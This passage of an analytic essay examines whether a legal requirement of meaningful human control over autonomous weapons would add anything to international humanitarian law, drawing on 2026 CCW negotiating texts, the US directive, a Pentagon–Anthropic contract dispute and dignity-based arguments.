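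There is still some room between the two. First, a data link or a second reviewer might cost money and cause a few missed targets without endangering anybody. A commander can argue under the existing duties that such a measure is not feasible, because feasibility takes military considerations into account. A treaty could rule out that argument without breaching Crootof's floor. Second, the example supplies exact error rates, but a real commander may have only test results from a different climate against a different enemy. A rule that keeps a person involved until somebody has produced good evidence would then assign the burden of proof, and IHL does not settle who bears it.

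### The officer who approves strikes unread

In the fourth case, software sends an officer a list of targets, and the officer approves each one without opening the file. Campaigners and American officials both reject this kind of reflexive approval. Horowitz and Scharre illustrate it with a person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. Crootof calls such a person a rubber stamp and probably a scapegoat.

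An officer who approves each strike without verifying the target breaches existing duties if nobody else has checked it, even if every strike happens to hit a tank. The officer also fails ICRAC's conditions. The case is more awkward for a simple rule that a person must approve each strike, because the officer complies with that rule. Requiring "meaningful" control would rule out the officer's conduct, but a critic can reply that the duty to verify targets already does so.

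The exception in the table comes from ordinary military practice. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on an ICRC blog, Ekelhof (2018) describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended type and number of bombs. The pilot flies to the point from which the bombs can reach the compound, the computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the target, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

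Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already examined the compound, and the pilot can reasonably rely on their work, even though the pilot taken alone looks a lot like the person with the light bulb. Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, concludes that asking whether the operator has meaningful control may be a mistake, because control is spread across many people at different stages of planning. The better question is how the whole organisation keeps control over the critical decisions. Ekelhof also warns that a new rule based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

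Ekelhof's description is a strong objection to definitions that look only at the person who fires, but it is less useful for defending autonomous weapons. Somebody in the F-16's chain of command knows that the target is this compound and has considered who might be inside. With the munition over the desert, nobody at any stage knows which radar it will hit, and they couldn't work it out by combining what they know. A supporter of human control can therefore accept Ekelhof's whole description and still ask that at least one person in the chain has considered each target.

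Schuller's test makes the unread approvals harder to judge. If testing shows that the software complies reliably enough with IHL, Schuller requires no human approval before a strike, so the officer carelessly performed a step that the law did not require. On that reading of the existing duties, the software's test record counts as verification, and the law permits what ICRAC's conditions forbid. On a stricter reading, a person must verify the targets whenever that is feasible, and the officer has broken the law. Whether existing law and ICRAC's conditions differ in this case therefore depends on which reading is correct, and a treaty that settled that dispute either way would not be redundant.

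### Defining control without mentioning the law

One way to avoid the circularity is to describe control by what people do, without referring to legality. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who have worked out this approach in the most detail, begin with three roles that people must keep. As "fail-safe actors", people prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As "accountability attractors", they remain in a position where a court could hold them responsible for a crime. As "moral agency enactors", they ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

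To turn these roles into rules, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels of control:

1. A person selects the targets and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can abort.
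5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that people set at the start, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. States may agree on exceptions, written as "if-then" rules about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as missiles and shells, and operates in a sufficiently orderly environment, level 4 is enough. *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), a shorter, earlier version of the proposal, allowed level 4 for purely defensive weapons in general, so the later version is stricter about systems that might fire at crewed aircraft. Level 3 may be enough when people have chosen the targets during planning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed. Long loitering, machine learning and swarming count in favour of levels 1 and 2. Level 5 is unacceptable unless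 the limits on time and area are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person.

Under this scheme the ship's gun is acceptable and the desert munition is not, because 72 hours and 500 square kilometres are far from tight limits. The system with the 1% error rate may suggest targets, but by default a person has to choose among them. The officer with the unread list formally reaches level 3, so Amoroso and Tamburrini add requirements for training and for software that can explain its recommendations. They acknowledged in 2019 that explanations from the most advanced learning systems were still hard to obtain.

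Other proposals have fewer elements. In *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's university, Cook recommends testing a system on time, geography and "discernment". The simplest version would be a numerical limit. If a treaty limited unsupervised searches to 12 hours and 50 square kilometres (again, invented numbers), an officer could apply it with a clock and a map, without knowing anything about proportionality.

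None of these definitions is circular. Amoroso and Tamburrini appeal to IHL and criminal law to justify the three roles, but a rule can serve a legal purpose without being defined in legal terms. Critics still have other replies.

Critics can reply that the scheme escapes circularity by accepting the other half of the dilemma, since it forbids the desert munition and still needs a reason for doing so. The three roles are meant to supply that reason, but IHL already aims to prevent attacks on civilians, so the justification has to come from accountability and moral agency. Crootof adds that breaking control into factors is productive, but that states that once argued about "meaningful" will argue about "informed" or "sufficient" instead. Amoroso and Tamburrini's "sufficiently structured" environment is open to the same dispute. A numerical ceiling avoids it, but critics can call the ceiling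 arbitrary, because three days over an empty desert may be safer than twenty minutes over a market. The market example is the weaker part of that objection, since the general duties would still forbid an unlawful attack that stayed within the ceiling. The drawback is that the ceiling would also stop harmless attacks in the desert.

Critics can also object to the default, which requires a person to choose the targets of any weapon that states have not exempted, even if the weapon has proved safer without one. Where states decide by consensus, a single state could block an exemption. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the default as prudent because nobody can predict well how complex weapons will behave in disorderly surroundings. That defence is reasonable while the evidence is poor, but it weakens as the evidence improves, and under the scheme only another agreement can lift the restriction.

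They offer the British Brimstone missile as a sign that armed forces already accept limits like theirs. In one mode, Brimstone searches a "kill box" that an operator has marked out and attacks the targets it finds there. It can't loiter, so an operator who isn't confident that there are targets in the box will probably waste the missile. The original version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. The episode shows that a major military power wanted more human control in that campaign. Critics can also cite it as an example of a state achieving this through its own rules of engagement, without a treaty on human control. But rules of engagement apply to a particular campaign, and a government can write looser ones for the next war.

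### A specific rule that serves a general duty

The dilemma also overlooks a common kind of rule, one that forbids more than a general duty does but has the same purpose. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) looks for precedents in disarmament law, which already prohibits several weapons that lack human control. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines is a closer model for states that want to regulate a weapon and keep using it.

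The protocol repeats the general duties not to use mines indiscriminately and to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, then adds much more specific rules. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand must either mark, fence and monitor the minefield to keep civilians out, or use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. No more than one in ten of these self-destructing mines may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

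An army that lays long-lived anti-personnel mines in an empty desert without marking them breaks the protocol even if no civilian ever goes there, although it might satisfy the general duties. The stricter rule still exists to protect civilians. The drafters did not leave the decision to each commander's forecast because people who lay mines are bad at predicting who will walk there years later, and they have an interest in predicting that nobody will.

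The same argument can be made about the munition in the desert. Its supporters have stipulated that the area will stay empty, but a treaty has to work for commanders who only believe it will. A limit on time and area, or a requirement to keep a recall link, would stop some harmless attacks in order to prevent attacks that planners wrongly expected to be harmless. This meets the demand for a separate reason without appealing to any new value. But supporters then have to show that commanders misjudge these situations often enough to justify giving up the harmless attacks.

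Mines also show what can happen when states rely on general terms alone. Crootof recalls that campaigners considered anti-personnel mines already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. Both sides were applying the same principle, which leaves much more room for disagreement than a specified failure rate does.

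Critics can reasonably reply that states wrote the mines protocol after decades of civilian casualties, when they knew fairly well how mines went wrong, and that they have no comparable record for most autonomous weapons. Mines are also much more alike than autonomous weapons are. A 12-hour limit might suit a radar-hunting munition, but not a ship's gun that has to stay on automatic throughout a dangerous passage. States would need different limits for different weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules provide, and would have to negotiate each one separately. Critics can add that the protocol works without the phrase "meaningful human control". If specific limits are what make the rules useful, states could adopt the limits and drop the phrase.

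The mines protocol is a good precedent for limits on time and area, but a much weaker one for a rule that a person must choose or approve every target. A mine that deactivates sooner endangers fewer civilians, whatever else is uncertain about it. Much the same is true of a munition that stops searching sooner, as long as the commander does not replace it with something worse. Requiring human approval of each target is not guaranteed to reduce the danger, because a reviewer can make a good decision worse, as Hua's supervisor does.

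## What states say and do about human control

States set the limits on mines by treaty, but customary law can bind them without one. If custom already required human control over weapons, a new treaty clause would only put an existing duty in writing.

### Whether custom already requires human control

A practice becomes a customary rule when states follow it generally and consistently because they think the law requires it, a belief that lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments nearly always roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, but this is not a customary rule because they don't think the law requires it. On the usual view, a state that openly and persistently objects while a rule is forming is not bound by it.

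State practice is fairly uniform for supervised defensive systems like the ship's gun, which crews can generally switch off. But navies have good non-legal reasons to keep a sailor near the switch, such as to avoid shooting down their own helicopters. For most other weapons, outsiders can't see how armed forces choose targets, so the evidence is largely what diplomats say.

On 1 September 2026, during the GGE's final session, Türkiye's delegate fully supported human control as a policy, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). But the delegate said that practice was still forming and had not yet produced a freestanding customary rule. The American delegate agreed that control and judgment have no status in customary law.

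Midway through November's review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Their support is ambiguous evidence of what they think the law already requires. A government may want a treaty because it thinks a duty of human control exists and should be written down, or because it thinks no such duty exists and one should. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, takes a clearer position. It proposes universal recognition that weapons which kill without any meaningful human control are "prohibited by international law as it stands now". But parliamentarians don't speak for their governments, and there would be little need to propose universal recognition if states already agreed.

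Türkiye is therefore probably right that no separate customary rule of human control exists. This poses a problem for the objection that a human control requirement would be redundant. If neither custom nor any treaty contains such a rule, a clause creating one would add something, unless the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already imply it. Governments that call existing law "sufficient" often mean that it is good enough, not that it already contains the requirement.

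### The American position since 2016

The US position on human control has changed less than its wording. American diplomats had objected to "meaningful human control" since 2016, and in March 2026 they preferred "good faith human judgement and care", which does not mention control.

"Good faith" protects a commander who judged honestly on the information available at the time. The American delegate traced this standard to the GGE's 2019 report. "Care" is a weaker substitute for control because, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out, it does not include the ability to act.

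On 1 September, the American delegate said that control and human judgment are "components of IHL compliance" but are not, and should not become, legal rules or standards. According to the delegate, people use judgment to work out what the law requires and measures of control to carry out their conclusions, and a commander who omits one particular measure has not necessarily broken the law.

The distinction is sound, but it does not rule out making a component into a rule. Working brakes are a component of complying with a driver's duty not to run people over, and most countries also require them separately, even for slow drivers who have never hit anyone. A better American argument is that states have different treaty obligations and implement them differently, so they may not all need the same measures.

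### Nine months of drafting

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the GGE and kept a "rolling text", a draft revised as states commented. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), stated that no part had consensus until the whole text did. States discussed it in March. The chair issued new drafts in June and July, then suggested further changes in August before the last session. The main wording on the human role changed as follows.

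| Version | Phrase | Related provisions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" | The basis for the March session |
| June and July 2026 | "human judgment and control" | The measures include a limit on the number of engagements; the July draft adds that constant direct human control is not implied |
| August 2026 | "control and human judgment" | People may exercise control indirectly, provided they determine that the use will comply with IHL; the limit on engagements is gone |
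| Final report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | A separate prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit is gone |

Sweden's delegate recalled that states had shown broad support for "meaningful human control" for many years, and that Sweden and many others had accepted "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the first phrase in the table, as a compromise.

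The paragraph numbers in delegates' statements can mislead because the numbering changed. The control paragraph was number 36 in the July draft. It became 35 on 3 September, when the chair deleted an earlier paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair deleted that paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. By the last afternoon, the paragraphs on measures and legal reviews had moved up one more place.

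### Which word "human" describes

The chair reversed the order of "judgment" and "control" because several delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. The phrase "human judgment and control" seems to require both to be human, while "control and human judgment" requires only the judgment to be human.

According to the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the change that afternoon. Israel objected to the older phrase because people may take it to mean that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The delegate said that in practice people may exercise judgment when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The British delegate argued that an armed force needs other controls besides human mechanisms, including how it governs its people and equipment throughout a weapon's life. The American delegate said that weapons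 have contained automated controls for decades, and that these carry out human judgments.

Pakistan's delegate replied that people take all the measures in question. They limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. The delegate added that if the text attached "human" only to "judgment", a reader could conclude that a machine might control itself. Portugal's delegate raised the same concern, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

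For the munition over the farming district, the dispute is mostly about wording, because its self-destruct timer is an automated control that the officer set. The two phrases differ more when a weapon's own software supervises the attack. Suppose the software watches for civilians through a camera and calls off the attack if it detects any. Under the reversed phrase, a government could count the software as the control and require people only to judge that it works well enough. Under the older phrase, the government would have to identify something a person does to control the weapon. The reversed phrase therefore allows more, though a government could have respectable reasons for preferring it, since the software might do better than a tired operator.

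Norway's delegate was sceptical of the reversed order and wanted the text to make clear that people interpret the law, apply it to the facts and can then apply the result to the weapon. Panama's delegate rejected the complaint that human control is a new or vague idea, since states had discussed it for more than ten years, and argued that it helps establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Both would accept the reversed order if the rest of the paragraph was strong enough, so delegates went on to argue about the next sentence.

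### A decision beforehand or a lasting ability to act

The chair's August text allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. The officer with the radar-hunting munition could probably meet this condition at six in the morning by studying the test data and the map and honestly concluding that the use will comply. The officer might then be unable to stop the munition for the next nine hours.

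Pakistan's delegate called this a question of grammar with large consequences. The words "provided they determine" could make the determination a substitute for control. On that reading, a state would meet the requirement by predicting in good faith that a weapon would comply, even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards.

Ireland proposed a different sentence, which would require people, however they exercise control, to keep the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances. They would also have to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". The Irish delegate said that a decision made before activation means less the longer a weapon operates, and that this wording would stop a single such decision from replacing human judgment indefinitely. Norway suggested adding that people must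 be able to act when changing circumstances require them to reassess.

Under Ireland's wording, the officer would probably need either a data link to the munition or a box so small and a flight time so short that the decision made at six remained good until the end. Singapore's delegate objected that a capacity lasting throughout the operation seemed to mean constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy. The Irish text expressly ruled out that reading, and the delegate insisted that existing practice already met the standard. But the text did not explain how someone could keep that capacity during a three-second engagement. It would have been clearer if it had named the cases where limits set beforehand are enough.

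Israel and the United States thought that even the chair's milder sentence demanded too much. The American delegate said that people must make certain judgments in good faith, but that existing law does not require a specific determination of legal compliance and that making one is not always practically possible. Israel's delegate wanted to replace the determination with the condition that the use "will comply with applicable IHL". Any lawful use would meet that condition, which is the circular definition that critics accuse campaigners of using.

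Israel proposed a similar change to the list of practical measures. Under the chair's draft, a weapon's targets and mission parameters should not change substantially unless a person made or authorised the change. Israel would have prohibited only changes that would violate IHL. An engineer could check compliance with the chair's rule by looking for a person's authorisation, but would have to apply the existing IHL duties to check compliance with Israel's version.

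### Measures that commanders must take or may choose

States also disagreed about whether the measures in the list were requirements. South Korea, Canada, Israel and Türkiye regarded them as examples that may suit some circumstances, while Ireland wanted them to be mandatory. The Irish delegate warned that if states accepted the reversed phrase and made the measures illustrative, the text would lose its main value and merely restate IHL. Ireland, a supporter of human control, thus conceded that a weak enough text would be redundant. The ICRC's delegate considered the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although their details vary.

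Delegates disagreed about limiting the number of engagements. Norway's delegate thought that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number would keep a weapon's behaviour close to what its commander intended. Türkiye's delegate supported dropping the limit, saying that it does not suit operations by several coordinated platforms because nobody can usefully fix a number for them in advance. Italy's delegate doubted that the limit would be an effective form of control and feared that it could lead to more weapons. That seems plausible, because an armed force limited to two engagements per drone could send five drones to carry out ten. A limit for the whole operation would avoid this problem, but it would not resolve Türkiye's concern about coordinated platforms.

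### What the group adopted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair summarised it for the treaty's parties the following week, and a United Nations transcript records the main points. The report includes a requirement for control and human judgment, to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and specifies how people exercise them.

The reference to armed conflict was another concession. The August text had mentioned "international law, in particular IHL". American and Israeli diplomats worried that this would bring in obligations from other bodies of law, and the American delegate suggested borrowing words from the CCW's preamble. Norway's delegate thought the new wording would have much the same effect, because other law that applies during armed conflict, such as human rights law, would still be included.

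The report also defines which weapons need this control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the definition is broad because it depends on what a system can do. According to a further United Nations transcript, the chair explained an exclusion before adoption. The definition does not cover a system when planners have picked out a specific target or formation, but it does when they specify only a class of targets and the system identifies which objects belong to it. The American directive draws a similar line. Brazil had wanted to narrow the exclusion, because planners may know exactly which vehicle they want to hit but nothing about the circumstances in which the weapon will find it.

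*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the June draft and finds many safeguards missing, including the limit on engagements, the requirement that a person authorise substantial changes to targets or missions, and language on predictability. Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before adoption, so some version of that measure lasted at least until the final evening.

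The Turkish delegate also stated for the record that references to control and human judgment did not create legal standards beyond existing IHL, and that each "must" reflected only the obligations a particular state already had. The delegate added that accepting the text did not mean accepting that it stated settled customary law. Such statements make it harder to cite a state's consent later as evidence of legal belief, so the consensus report does little to establish a customary rule.

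Austria's delegate complained the next week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Austria still considered the report a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch took a similar view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Support for negotiating from the group's text had grown from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

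### The mandate from the review conference

The GGE recommended that the parties to the November review conference endorse its set of elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of deliberation would not resolve anything. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Its delegate called human control an important means of complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes.

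On 21 November the parties compromised on a mandate to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. Switzerland can treat the mandate as permission to start drafting, and Russia can still insist that nobody has agreed to a treaty. Neither the mandate nor the September report settles whether "control and human judgment" will become a legal duty.

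### Why states fight over a phrase that supposedly adds nothing

Governments may object to a human control requirement because it would bind them. They would probably accept a redundant one readily. Türkiye's delegate said that weapons facing jamming or cyberattack may need to defend themselves, navigate and finish their missions without waiting for a person to authorise each change. The American delegate doubted that two proposed measures, on changing mission parameters and on deactivating a weapon, would always be necessary to implement the rules on attack. If the delegate was right, making those measures mandatory would add to existing law.

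The other explanation is that people would misread the phrase. Lawyers usually assume that each provision in a legal text has some effect, so a court, an ally or a campaigner might later read new meaning into a sentence that merely repeated existing duties. A government that sincerely believes the phrase adds nothing would then have a good reason to keep it out. This is roughly Israel's concern about "human judgment and control", and the chair took it seriously enough to change the order of the words.

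Delegations disagreed about whether a now-deleted prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit added to existing law. 한겨레21 reports that on 2 September the American delegation objected that the clause duplicated another paragraph, which already said that people may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Israel's delegation objected that part of the clause went beyond existing law. In its view, IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm on the information available, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. Austria's delegation replied that the clause fully reflected existing obligations and that nobody had objected to it before.

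The American and Israeli objections cannot both be right, because existing law either contains that condition or doesn't. The clause would have changed the law if Israel is right, and would at least have settled a point that Israel disputes if Austria is right. So a clause that one government considers redundant can still be useful, because other governments read the law differently.

Some of the resistance probably has little to do with the wording. Türkiye's delegate said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty, and a government that wants to prevent a treaty has reason to weaken any draft, whatever it says about control. But opposition to a treaty cannot explain why states argued so specifically about who may authorise a change of target or how many engagements a weapon may carry out. The fear of new obligations better explains those arguments, and the fear of misreading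 fits the dispute over the general phrase.

### An American policy that asks for human judgment

In 2012, the Pentagon voluntarily adopted a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it has kept that requirement since. So armed forces can evidently work with a requirement of this kind, at least when they write it themselves.

The directive contributes less to customary law than its age might suggest, because the department adopted it as policy and can rewrite it, and American diplomats deny that the law contains a standard of control and judgment. The waiver procedure also separates law from policy. The deputy secretary can waive the check that a weapon's design allows appropriate human judgment, but not the legal review.

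Some of the directive's requirements also cover dangers outside the rules on attack. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes a requirement that weapons be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". If an enemy took over an American drone and used it against American tanks, the attack might comply with distinction and proportionality, but the department would still have lost control of a weapon.

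The directive therefore weakens one version of the redundancy objection. A government that relied only on the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions would not need separate rules on human judgment and unauthorised takeover. Critics of a human control requirement can answer that such rules belong in policy, because the department can adapt them to a particular weapon without asking 127 other states, but supporters can point out that the department can also loosen them. The words "appropriate levels" also set no minimum, so an outsider cannot use them to determine which weapon would have too little human judgment.

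### "Any lawful use"

In 2026 the same question arose in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted contracts with AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two explicit exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that current AI models were too unreliable to use in fully autonomous weapons. He did not argue that all such weapons are illegal, or that nobody should ever build one. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. When neither side gave way, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

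Anthropic's exception seems to have added something to the law, since both sides were willing to accept losses to keep their positions. Neither IHL nor the American directive bans fully autonomous weapons, so some uses that the exception would have prevented could be lawful. A purely legal standard would let the department decide, weapon by weapon, whether the model was reliable enough, while the exception would have ruled out the whole category until Anthropic agreed to lift it.

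But the Pentagon also objected to a supplier setting the limit, so its resistance does not show that it planned to build such weapons. A government can reject a supplier's veto over its operations and still accept the same limit in a law or a treaty. The Pentagon said it had no interest in such weapons, so it would seem to lose little by accepting a treaty limit, but its diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules in the same year.

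OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and published part of the wording. Its models were available for all lawful purposes, but could not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Like the circular definition of meaningful human control, that clause takes its limit from other rules. It may still be useful as a contractual promise to follow those rules. But the directive has no general requirement that a person approve each target, and the clause would not by itself add one.

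## Whether human control protects dignity

A control requirement that goes beyond existing law needs its own justification. Supporters who appeal to dignity argue that a machine can wrong the people it kills even if it kills them lawfully. Testing this claim requires a weapon that targets people, unlike the munition that hunts radars. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to patrol a mountain trail overnight and shoot anyone in enemy uniform. Only enemy soldiers use the trail. The drone detects a soldier carrying water to a bunker and fires. The soldier was a lawful target, no civilian was near, and the officer had checked the drone's test record beforehand. At least on the American reading of the law, nobody has breached the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.

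### The argument in steps

Most versions of the argument have roughly this form:

1. To kill a person when no human being has weighed that death is to treat the person as an object.
2. This is a wrong even if the person is a lawful target.
3. Distinction, proportionality and precautions permit some killings of this kind.
4. Human control ensures that somebody weighs the death.
5. Human control therefore protects something that the three duties do not.

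The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that the target of an autonomous weapon becomes a thing to destroy, with no chance, however slim, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, write that the victim becomes a data point in a machinery that has no conception of what taking a life means. They cite the German constitution, which forbids treating people as objects or as means to an end.

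Asaro (2012) reaches a similar view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* by analogy with courts. A defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits the case, and Asaro argues that answering it requires human reason. He concludes that an army likewise may not hand the authority to kill to an automated process, even one that measurably outperforms people.

The second step is harder to defend, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who are bathing or smoking a cigarette. But the law restricts what they may do to people they may kill. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, gives the example of mutilating a dead enemy, which causes no suffering but is wrong because it expresses contempt. Heyns points out that even where international law allows the death penalty, it forbids stoning. These examples show that a lawful target can still be wronged, but they don't show that a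 drone on a trail wrongs its target.

Sparrow argues that a means of killing can be disrespectful in itself. The officer who launches a drone doesn't personally fire its missiles, so the means of killing the officer has chosen is the whole drone. This is a good answer to the common objection that a soldier dies from the same missile whether a drone or a helicopter crew fires it.

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to give dignity more prominence than distinction. Better sensors may overcome the objection that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that objection also implies that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers. Campaigners have been slow to take this advice. The summary of Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published just before last month's review conference, warns about the danger to civilians.

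Asaro would dispute the third step, because Asaro holds that IHL already implicitly requires human judgment for each use of lethal force. If so, the killing on the trail was unlawful, and a treaty would only make the reason explicit. Anyone who uses dignity to answer the redundancy objection therefore has to disagree with Asaro, one of the dignity argument's best-known proponents.

### Artillery crews and minefields

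Gunners who shell a trench kill people they never see, and nobody considers each death individually. A mine kills whoever steps on it. If the first step of the argument is correct as it stands, armies were violating dignity on a large scale long before anyone built an autonomous weapon.

Sparrow, who supports a ban, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to people must be aimed at them as persons. Neither a drone nor a rifle can take that attitude towards the water carrier, so the attitude that matters is that of the officer who sent the drone. That officer doesn't know who will be killed, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates or a soldier who lays a mine. Sparrow accepts that if respect is possible with those weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with a drone.

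Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Convention partly determines what counts as desecrating a corpse, and Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses profound disrespect. Sparrow concedes that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it can still justify a treaty. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Conventions also change, so Sparrow's objection will weaken if the public gets used to these weapons.

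Heyns's stronger reply concerns timing. He requires deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, not before every release of force. He objects to deciding on deaths in advance and in the abstract, which he compares to a mandatory death penalty, where legislators decide that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge may consider the particular case. A battery commander who orders a barrage is judging an existing situation, such as particular troops in a particular trench, whereas the officer with the drone decided before dawn to approve the death of anybody who fits a description.

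That difference is real, but it is one of degree. The troops may have left the trench ten minutes before the shells land, and an officer could release a drone over a trench for two minutes. A minefield can stay active for years, so it is worse than either by this measure. Anyone who accepts Heyns's reply should therefore condemn anti-personnel mines even where no civilian ever goes, and should object little to the two-minute drone. This position is consistent, but it only supports limits on how long and how widely a machine may search for people, not a complete ban on machines selecting them.

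### The freedom not to shoot

In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. The philosopher Michael Walzer made the story famous, and *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky 2025) bases a new version of the dignity argument on it. IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never requires them to. A human sniper above the trail might let the water carrier pass out of pity, or for no clear reason. If a machine replaces the sniper, neither side can hope that the carrier will be spared.

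According to Heyns, a killing in war normally has to be lawful, and a person also has to think it warranted in that case. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. If armies set them to use all the force the law allows, they will kill soldiers whom a human enemy might have spared.

This is the dignity literature's best reply to the redundancy objection, because the three duties do not cover the matter. Proportionality limits harm to civilians, so the deaths of enemy soldiers cannot breach it, however many there are.

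The argument also has trouble with artillery, since a soldier under shellfire can't hope that the gunners will see him and decide to spare him. Engineers might also program drones to spare soldiers who are unarmed or carrying water. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to do it. They add that a drone showing restraint would still only be following its program. That difference may matter philosophically, but presumably not to the soldier who is spared.

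Their emphasis on choice for its own sake is harder to accept. They want to preserve the hope that an enemy will relent, even on a whim. But an enemy acting on a whim can also kill someone whom a more predictable opponent would have spared, and it isn't obvious why being at the mercy of a whim is good for anybody's dignity. The argument is stronger when it focuses on the lives that restraint saves.

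### Fewer deaths and flawed soldiers

Suppose shepherds do sometimes use the trail. Over a season, human patrols would kill 40 enemy soldiers and, by mistake, six shepherds, while drones would kill 50 soldiers and two shepherds. (The numbers are invented.) If the drones were forbidden on grounds of dignity, four more shepherds would die.

Heyns replies that the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival, so saving lives cannot simply outweigh dignity. But a shepherd shot by a frightened soldier loses a dignified life too. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court held, among other things, that this would violate the dignity of the people on board, even if it saved many others on the ground. The ruling gives his argument limited support, because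 the passengers were innocent captives, whereas the law allows soldiers to kill the water carrier.

Shany and Shereshevsky make the more modest claim that dignity raises the standard of proof. They accept that autonomous weapons could reduce suffering so much that dignity has to give way. Their position is easier to defend, but it makes dignity a reason for caution rather than an absolute bar. In the example, the drones also kill ten more soldiers. IHL offers no way to weigh those ten deaths against the four shepherds, because it does not count lawful enemy deaths as a harm.

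Asaro argues that accuracy and dignity are compatible, because a system that distinguishes civilians from combatants better than people can could advise a person who then decides. This is a good answer only when there is time for a person to decide and a working radio link, which the enemy may jam.

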